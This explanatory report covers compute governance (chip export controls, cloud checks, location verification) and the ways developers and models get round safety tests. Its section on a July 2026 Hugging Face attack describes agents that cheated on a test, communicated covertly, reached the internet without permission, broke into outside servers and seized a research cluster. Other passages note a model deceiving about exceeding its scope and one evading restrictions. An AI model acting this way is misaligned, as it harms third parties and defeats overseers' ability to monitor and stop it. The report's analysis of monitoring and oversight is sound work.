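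The United States can intervene at every step because its export law covers some goods that foreign companies make abroad using American technology. In 2023, it applied this rule worldwide to AI chips destined for any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China (Mondaq, *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules*, 2023). This is the chokepoint effect that Farrell and Newman describe.

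### Why governance researchers chose compute

Training a model takes data, algorithms and compute. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) why governments should pay particular attention to compute. They give four reasons:

- It is detectable. Large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power.
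- It is excludable. A supplier can keep a physical chip from a customer, but it is much harder to stop someone from copying data, an algorithm or a trained model.
- It is quantifiable. People can count chips and measure how much work they can do.
- A few companies dominate several steps of the supply chain.

These properties could let a government see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the means to do it, and enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues also warned that badly designed controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

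A large training run is hard to hide because it needs so many chips. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and training might use 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. At that rate, one chip would need nearly 8,000 years to reach Illinois's audit threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A developer with 100,000 chips could reach it in a month, but would need a very large building and as much power as a small city.

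A single chip is much easier to hide than a data centre, so the four properties make compute more useful for controlling the largest projects than for controlling every user.

### The proposed mechanisms and their status

| Mechanism | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Export licences | US law since 2022, with many changes |
| Reports of large training runs | US federal duty withdrawn in January 2025; EU duty in force |
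| Customer checks by cloud providers | General US proposal from 2024 apparently never finished; checks for Chinese and some other customers in force since 19 November 2026 |
| Location verification | US bill awaiting a final vote; Nvidia requires it of some customers |

An export licence is government permission to send a particular product to a particular customer or country. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, began requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to China. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, wanted to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production* (2022).

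Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just outside the limits. In 2023, BIS changed how it measured chips, partly to stop buyers from getting around the rule by combining many smaller chips. In December 2024, it extended the controls to advanced memory and more foreign-made equipment, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks for the factories that make and package chips. A factory must now presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless the designer has the required status or the factory can show otherwise.

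That month the Biden administration also published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for AI chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rescission also removed a control on exporting the trained parameters of AI models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes.

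A reporting duty requires less of developers than a licence does. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told companies to inform the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and BIS proposed a rule to collect regular reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule took effect. In Europe, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10²⁵ threshold. The state laws in Illinois and California don't require a report on each training run.

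In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and help enforce rules. Verification would include identifying the customer, adding up its compute use and estimating whether it is training or running a model. A provider could make a rough estimate without reading the customer's data, because training usually keeps many chips working together for weeks and exchanging large amounts of data. A customer could still confuse the provider by splitting the work among several clouds.

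In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those training large models. It apparently never finished that rule. The remote-access rule of November 2026 requires checks for a narrower purpose. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, the exporter is presumed to know of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

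The rule also applies to chips already installed in a data centre if the data centre starts using them for such customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by having another firm rent the chips and train the model for it, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

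BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

The limit is therefore about 750 H100s. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that TechCrunch reached the same figure. At 40 percent of full speed, 750 chips would perform a little under 10²⁵ operations in a year. So a Chinese company renting just under the limit would need about a year to train a model at the EU's threshold, and more than ten years to train one at Illinois's.

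The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one. A company might therefore stay under it by renting 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres. It would struggle to train one model across all of them, but could easily run ten copies of a finished model.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to expand its powers that Congress has not passed. A court might rule that BIS can regulate the shipment of a chip but not how a foreign company later rents it out.

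### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would help officials find out whether a buyer in Singapore, for example, had sent its chips on to China. In one method, a server at a known location sends a chip a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature that other computers can't copy. Nothing travels faster than light, so the time between the message and the reply limits how far away the chip can be:

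maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of it, which rules out mainland China. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. If the smuggler disconnects the chip, officials would know that something might be wrong but not where the chip was.

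In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0. That version did not require location-tracking technology or a remote off switch, and it let the commerce secretary waive some rules that would harm American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The secretary could choose periodic audits instead. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that owners who know when an inspector is coming can bring chips back or move them away. Rehman says she has no legal training, but the problem is familiar from nuclear inspections.

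The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" that month. Nvidia, a member of the association, seems to have been more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, recalled the company's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment. His account became easier to believe on 30 November, when Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, to use software that can report where their chips are.

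By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to put the bill into the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. They had also agreed to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. None of the three was law yet.

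### The H200 and the need for two permissions

In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 is older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips but can still train advanced models. Officials apparently thought that limited sales would slow China's development of its own chips without giving up the American lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

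In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would deny licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, and began reviewing applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) explains that shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity Nvidia sold to American customers for domestic use, and that the chips had to pass independent tests in the United States. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 later that month for a bill that would let Congress block chip licences, and that David Sacks of the White House opposed the bill.

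Nvidia restarted production of H200 chips for China in March after receiving Chinese orders, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). By May, Washington had cleared ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had delivered no chips. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, which reportedly worried that someone could tamper with the chips while they passed through the United States, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026).

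China had set up its own approval process, in which its main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, considered each purchase. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Their combined total was about 5 percent of the more than 400,000 chips that Beijing had reportedly approved for three companies in January. Purchases now needed permission from two governments, and Beijing was stricter for most of the year.

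In November, two people familiar with the matter said that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China, including other chips of the same generation, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would pay for only 80,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the stored chips as sold, or the estimate may be too high.

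Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Beijing's refusals, the remote-access rule released a day earlier and growing anger in Congress could each have contributed.

### Smuggled, rented and domestic chips

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken into China. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Individual cases show that some operations are large. US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.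 A senator's office cites reports of at least eight networks with deals above $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Eight such deals would total at least $800 million, or about 27,000 chips at $30,000 each.

Prices give some idea of what this bypass costs. By the end of October 2026, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. These figures come from one person, and rising demand would push up prices even without export controls. But if they are right, American controls and Beijing's restrictions have made chips much more expensive for Chinese developers, but not impossible to get.

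Renting may have been a larger bypass than smuggling. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the remote-access rule could reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Even at $40,000 per chip, $44 billion would pay for 1.1 million chips. Nvidia expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting. Both could be right about the chips, since Nvidia can still sell a chip to someone else if a Chinese company can't rent it.

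Chinese companies can also buy weaker chips legally. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

Huawei makes the leading Chinese AI chips. According to a leaked transcript from May 2026, Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI developer DeepSeek, told investors that Huawei could make about 750,000 chips that year for all of China. He said he had wanted 200,000 to train a frontier model and received 16,000. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript's authenticity, but the account is consistent with reports that the company repeatedly failed to train a model on Huawei chips and returned to Nvidia chips for training, while using Huawei chips to run finished models.

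China's three largest contract chipmakers had 8.5 percent of the world market in the second quarter of 2026, down from a peak of about 9.7 percent in 2022, according to UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). They were growing, but TSMC grew more. Much of their business is in simple chips, so their market share is of limited use for judging the supply of AI chips.

Opponents of the controls argue that China would have kept buying American chips for years if Washington had let it. Nvidia once earned at least a fifth of its data centre revenue there, and Huawei now has a large protected market to improve in. In Emerson's terms, China is looking for another source. Supporters reply that Beijing wanted domestic chips long before 2022, and that a delay of several years is valuable while AI is improving so quickly. DeepSeek's shortage, if the transcript is genuine, suggests that the controls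 still hold back Chinese developers, but we can't infer from it whether China will be more or less dependent in ten years.

### Better algorithms and more computation in use

A compute threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months. If it halves every *h* months, the compute needed after *t* months is:

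*C*(*t*) = *C*(0) × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

With a halving time *h* of eight months, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 1.25 × 10²⁵ after two years. The confidence interval for *h* runs from 5 to 14 months, which gives a range of about 4 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵. The estimate also rests on models from 2012 to 2023, and progress may be faster or slower now. But at all three values of *h*, a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would miss the capability two years later.

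The growing share of compute that goes into using models also makes chips harder to use as a point of control. Training normally happens in a few large clusters, but a company can run a finished model in many smaller places, on older chips or on Huawei's. Some harmful uses also need very little compute. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network at a median cost of $168, and no limit on chips could stop an attack that cheap once the attacker had the model.

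The best argument for compute as a point of control is that better algorithms also help the developers with the most chips. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown pointed out in 2023 that algorithmic improvements let more people reach existing capabilities and let the largest developers reach new ones first. If the most serious dangers appear at the frontier, a regulator that watches the largest clusters will usually see those dangers before they spread. If somebody tells the regulator what the models can do, it could use that time to prepare defences.

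Using more computation to run models also strengthens the case for chips as a point of control in one respect. Running a million AI agents as researchers or hackers takes a huge number of chips, though a single attack may need few. A country with few chips could have a very good model and still be unable to use it widely. Commercial evidence supports this, since companies are buying far more chips even though each task needs less computation than it used to.

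Both arguments seem right, but about different goals. Controlling compute is a good way to limit who can train a frontier model or run millions of copies, but a bad way to keep a particular capability from everyone else for long. A regulator would also have to lower its thresholds regularly, and each change would bring more and smaller developers under its rules.

### Whose aims the controls serve

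Safety researchers have influenced how governments think about compute. They helped make training compute a common measure for deciding which models to regulate, and they worked on cloud checks and location verification before Congress took up the Chip Security Act. But companies such as ASML, TSMC and Nvidia hold the passage point, and the governments that can give those companies orders control it.

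These governments mostly use that control for national advantage and trade. The conditions for H200 sales protected American customers' supply and brought in revenue, but none required buyers to test their models for dangerous capabilities. BIS (2026) introduced the remote-access rule with a commitment to promote American technology worldwide for commercial purposes, alongside national security. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, so even the agency that grants the licences did not fully control their terms.

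Suppliers influence the rules too. In 2025, Nvidia lobbied successfully against the Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on its chips. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the measure, said the company had spent $5 million on the campaign. Nvidia's control depends on political support that it can lose, and it had much less success a year later, when the three stricter measures reached the defence bill.

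The new rule also treats customers differently based on where they are based rather than what they are building. For instance, companies based in the United States are exempt from the new licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia or Brazil, as long as their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. A frontier developer such as OpenAI could buy as many chips as it can afford, whatever its safety record. No government or supplier is known to have cut off a frontier developer's compute because its models were dangerous. OpenAI itself made the decision to pause training in 2026.

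Some safety researchers support the export controls anyway, arguing that a longer American lead would give the leading companies time to be careful. It might, but those companies also compete with each other and could spend the extra time racing. A stronger argument is that governments could later reuse the same tools for another purpose. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit training runs, they would need to find and count chips, and a location system built to catch smugglers could help.

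### Compute for safety research

Safety researchers need compute because some experiments require training models or running them many thousands of times, and most researchers depend on someone else to provide it.

Developers have the most compute to give, but they can change their minds. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to a new team that would work on controlling superhuman AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount. Developers also give free tokens to some outside researchers, such as METR.

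Nonprofits and grants provide smaller amounts of computing power. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, has offered researchers free use of a cluster with 256 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. The cluster has about 1.3 million TPP, the unit used in the remote-access rule, which is roughly a ninth of what a Chinese company can rent from one foreign data centre without a licence. AISI's Alignment Project offered up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits when it began in 2025. If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, the full amount would pay for about 250 chips for a year, or about four for each of the project's 60 research teams.

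Public supercomputers are much larger. Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. A team using the whole machine could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a year and a half, but many scientific fields share it. AISI has priority access to Britain's public AI computers, so it is better placed than most university groups. In the United States, the National Science Foundation began a pilot in 2024 that shares computing time and other resources among researchers, including those working on safety.

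Public supercomputers make researchers less dependent on developers for chips, but not for models. A university team with time on Isambard-AI can retrain an open-weight model, remove its safeguards or examine its internal workings. The team would still need OpenAI's permission to do any of this with GPT-6 Astra.

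## How developers and models get round the tests

A developer with enough chips can train a powerful model and use it internally without releasing it. If something goes wrong then, a test before public release comes too late. A model can also avoid the tests if the company doesn't count its launch as a release or rewrites its own promises, and a developer outside the arrangements can publish a similar model without testing it.

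| Way round | What the check assumes | How the assumption fails | Is it deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The danger begins at release | A model does harm during training or internal use | Mostly not, though companies choose how closely to monitor |
| Classification | Everyone agrees on what counts as a new release | The developer calls a release experimental, minor or restricted | Often hard to tell |
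| Revision | A company will keep its promise when that is expensive | The company changes the promise | Yes, and usually in public |
| Substitution | Dangerous models come only from developers that take part | Another developer publishes a comparable model | Rarely aimed at the tests |

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it Internal Model 1 and describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

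On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note for other agents in a software store that many of them could reach. Over the following weeks, agents turned the store into a message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Some also reached the internet without permission. One team at OpenAI noticed signs of both in late May. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff later rebuilt the store, but the people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

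Over the next few days, the agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained limited private data and got credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Meanwhile the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network, where they gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI investigated after a security alert on 19 July and connected its agents to the attack the next day. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

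The agents were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Most agents already had the correct answer through cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents recognised that the hacking was wrong and refused to join in, while others raised the same objection but carried on.

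A government test before release would not have prevented any of this. OpenAI had no plan to release Internal Model 1, so it had no reason to submit the model to AISI or the American centre. The harm also happened during the kind of testing that a release decision relies on, while OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards. AISI was also running models with reduced safeguards when its own agents misbehaved that month.

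OpenAI's safeguards for customers might have helped. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software ChatGPT uses could reduce how often models tried to compromise infrastructure during this test by more than a hundredfold. It believes that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the attack. OpenAI is also the main source for the events of May and June, since METR and Redwood's investigation did not cover them.

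There is no sign that OpenAI kept the model internal to avoid outside tests. Companies train many experimental models that they never sell. But poor monitoring was partly a choice. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings in the weeks before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Months earlier, two employees had emailed executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The New York Times viewed the messages, and DT Next carried its report as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took any security concerns seriously. If the report is right, OpenAI had accepted some of the risk that led to the attack,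 though it did not plan the attack itself.

### Models at work inside the company

Employees also use unreleased models for ordinary work, which researchers call internal deployment. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), these models may be set up differently from public products, have privileged access to company systems, and do more consequential work, such as helping to build the next model. When a public chatbot misbehaves, customers complain and the company often fixes the problem, but regulators and the public get no such signals from an internal model because outsiders can't see it.

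An internal model can also misbehave in ways that good tests don't predict. In the same month as the attack, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed them. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model further before restoring limited access. OpenAI found that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in real use.

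A few hundred employees can discover a problem before millions of customers do, which is a reason for cautious internal use before a public release. But the first people to encounter a dangerous failure may then be working with a model that has access to the company's own code.

The *Internal Deployment* paper compares AI with medicine. A drug company must send the American regulator detailed trial plans and results before and during testing, so officials know about a drug long before it goes on sale. A similar rule for AI would tell officials which models a company is training, what those models can access and what has gone wrong. It would be harder to run, though, because drug trials have distinct phases while a model can change from day to day. It would also give the government more of the developers' secrets.

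Some laws may already cover internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examined how legal texts use the word "deploy" and found that in most cases it could mean more than a public or commercial release. A few definitions explicitly include internal use. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Officials therefore depend on the developer to look for the risk.

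Companies can also interpret such laws narrowly. In May 2026, two months before the attack, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian law and the European code. The framework covers models OpenAI has released externally, but it covers internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that a model will get round human oversight. That was the relevant risk in the attack, but the wording still lets OpenAI decide which cases count.

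### Moving the checks into training

After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also began monitoring more of what models do with tools during training and tests. Staff who receive a serious alert should stop the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

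On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard an aspiration and doubted that safety cases for AI could be as rigorous as those in these industries, because models acquire unexpected behaviour as they become more capable.

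*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the steps of the proposed review. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to check the claims. If a newly discovered problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case, the company must be ready to pause every run that relied on that case.

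The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* points out that the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's use inside or outside the company. OpenAI narrowed that gap on 18 November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before its release. The company also decided to train its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's own advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee them.

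A veto held by senior staff is much better placed than a pre-release test to stop harm during training. But OpenAI controls this passage point, because it writes the rules, gathers the evidence and decides whether the run continues. It also loses money when its leaders stop a run.

Developers do sometimes stop runs. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got round the internet restrictions on 20 September, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI has since built a control system that can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order. Eleven days is a significant delay in a close race, so the decision is good evidence that internal checks can matter. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if a rival were about to overtake OpenAI.

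An outside body could make these checks harder to bypass if it received the safety case before training and had the right to object. Amodei's November proposal would give regulators that role before release and internal use. For now, embedded evaluators such as METR come closest to an outside check.

Monitoring also works only while people can understand what a model is doing. The three researchers OpenAI fired in October had warned colleagues about possible new model designs that would be more capable but harder to understand or control, according to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI's research leaders agreed that keeping models monitorable would require an industry-wide commitment. A company that adopted such a design could follow every step of its safety review and still have much weaker evidence.

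### What counts as a new release

Many safety commitments apply when a developer releases a new frontier model. The developer decides what to call the model and when to describe it as released, so it has some influence over when its duties begin.

The best-known dispute is over Google's launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. Google released the model to the public on 25 March, labelled "experimental", without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's safety tests. It published a short card on 16 April. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other companies had promised to be open about how they assess the risks of their most advanced models. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking that promise.

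Google denied this, saying that it had tested the model for safety and would release documentation when the model left its experimental stage. The Seoul text set no deadline for publishing a report, so it is hard to show that Google violated its wording. But people could use the model during those three weeks even though it was labelled experimental. The dispute was mainly about disclosure, since nobody showed that Google had skipped its own tests. We can't tell from the label whether Google wanted to delay the report or routinely treated early versions this way.

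OpenAI made a similar distinction that April, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. That may have been a fair description of the model's abilities, but OpenAI itself decided whether it needed to write a report.

OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cyber risk. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the protections against misaligned behaviour that the company's own framework required at that level, and had therefore broken California's law. OpenAI replied that the disputed sentence, which it had written, required those protections only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that this one had not shown it could.

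Releasing a model only to a few selected customers reduces the number of people who can misuse it and is often a sensible precaution. But those customers use it for real work, and outside testers may not have seen it. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 reached American partners this way while AISI had no access.

Minor version numbers can be misleading too. GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authorised scope and was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI cancelled the release but hoped to train the underlying model further for later GPT-6 versions. A test of one version is therefore limited evidence about the next, even if both started from the same model.

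The obvious remedy is to base the duty on what has changed rather than on the model's name. Under its European commitments, OpenAI must revise a model's safety report if further training changes the model's capabilities or new connections to other software increase the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. At least every six months, it must also consider whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. The rule is sensible, but someone has to test the model to find out whether its capabilities have changed.

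A numerical trigger would leave less room for argument, but it would need careful drafting. Suppose that a law required a new test whenever an update added at least 10 percent to a model's training compute. A developer could make five updates of 9 percent each and never reach the limit:

1.09⁵ ≈ 1.54

The final model would have used 54 percent more compute than the version the testers saw. The rule would work better if it counted all the compute added since the last tested version. It would still miss changes that need little compute, such as giving a model access to a company's email.

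### Promises that companies rewrite

Most of the duties in these disputes are voluntary, so a company can also change them. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Such a policy names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company will need if its models develop them. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published before the Bletchley summit, said companies should also be prepared to pause development or deployment if those safeguards are missing.

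In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its ability to build more powerful models outpaced its ability to make them safe. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with one that separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards are inadequate, and would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

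| | Before February 2026 | After February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What could lead to a pause | Safeguards fall short of what the model needs | Serious risk, while Anthropic has a significant lead |
| Effect of a close rival | None written into the promise | Anthropic may continue |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors kept going. A careful company that stops could leave the frontier to less careful ones and lose the money and models it needs for safety research. The argument is serious, and Anthropic made the change openly. But the new wording removes the promise to pause when rivals are close behind, which is when pausing would hurt a company most and the promise matters most.

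OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for a model with High capability, and also during development for one with Critical capability. It allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must first confirm that the overall risk has changed and say publicly that it is making an adjustment. In early 2025, Google DeepMind similarly warned that one company's security measures would achieve much less if others did not adopt them.

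When several developers have such clauses, one can cite another's retreat to justify its own. If two developers each promise to pause only while clearly ahead, neither has to pause when they are level, even if both would gladly stop together. A promise to stop if named rivals also stop would avoid this, as long as each company could check that the others had stopped.

Companies also revise their policies when their models reach the limits. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that partly dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The timing looks suspicious, because a limit doesn't constrain a company that moves it just before crossing it. But OpenAI was also adding monitoring and stricter security at the time, and its staff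 could hardly have anticipated in 2023 that a swarm of agents would use a software store as a message board. To judge a revision, we need to compare the old and new requirements for the same model.

Companies' written promises are also a poor guide to their behaviour. OpenAI paused training in 2026 for reasons that its older framework hadn't spelled out, and Anthropic delayed its next model several months after weakening its promise to pause. Employees, governments and bad publicity can push a company to be more careful than its policy requires, but nobody outside the company can predict when these pressures will make it stop.

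Mandatory rules would take the decision to revise away from individual companies. In September, Lehane called for national safety requirements on OpenAI's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). By December, the company had proposed that developers agree on limits for how far AI may exceed human abilities and prove that their safeguards work before crossing each one. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. Whether it would stop any developer depends on the threshold and on how to pass, neither of which the proposal specified, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

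### Open-weight models a few months behind

Even if every American developer submitted every model to a test, a similar model might soon appear elsewhere. An attacker could then download it and run it without any company watching.

In July 2026, AISI published its first public estimate of how long open-weight models take to match closed models at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* pairs two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with the closed models whose results they matched. It estimates the lag between their release dates at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

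AISI tested the models in two ways. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst might solve to ones that need ten years' experience in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts at each task. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. The second was a set of simulated networks, including The Last Ones, which Claude Mythos Preview had completed in April. The Last Ones has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model seven months older that had not been among the best at hacking.

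The short tasks are better evidence because AISI had many more of them, and because a model that gets stuck in a simulated network may lack hacking skill or may just be bad at long tasks. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The biggest uncertainty is whether the lag will last, because the comparison used closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. Open developers may take longer to match those jumps.

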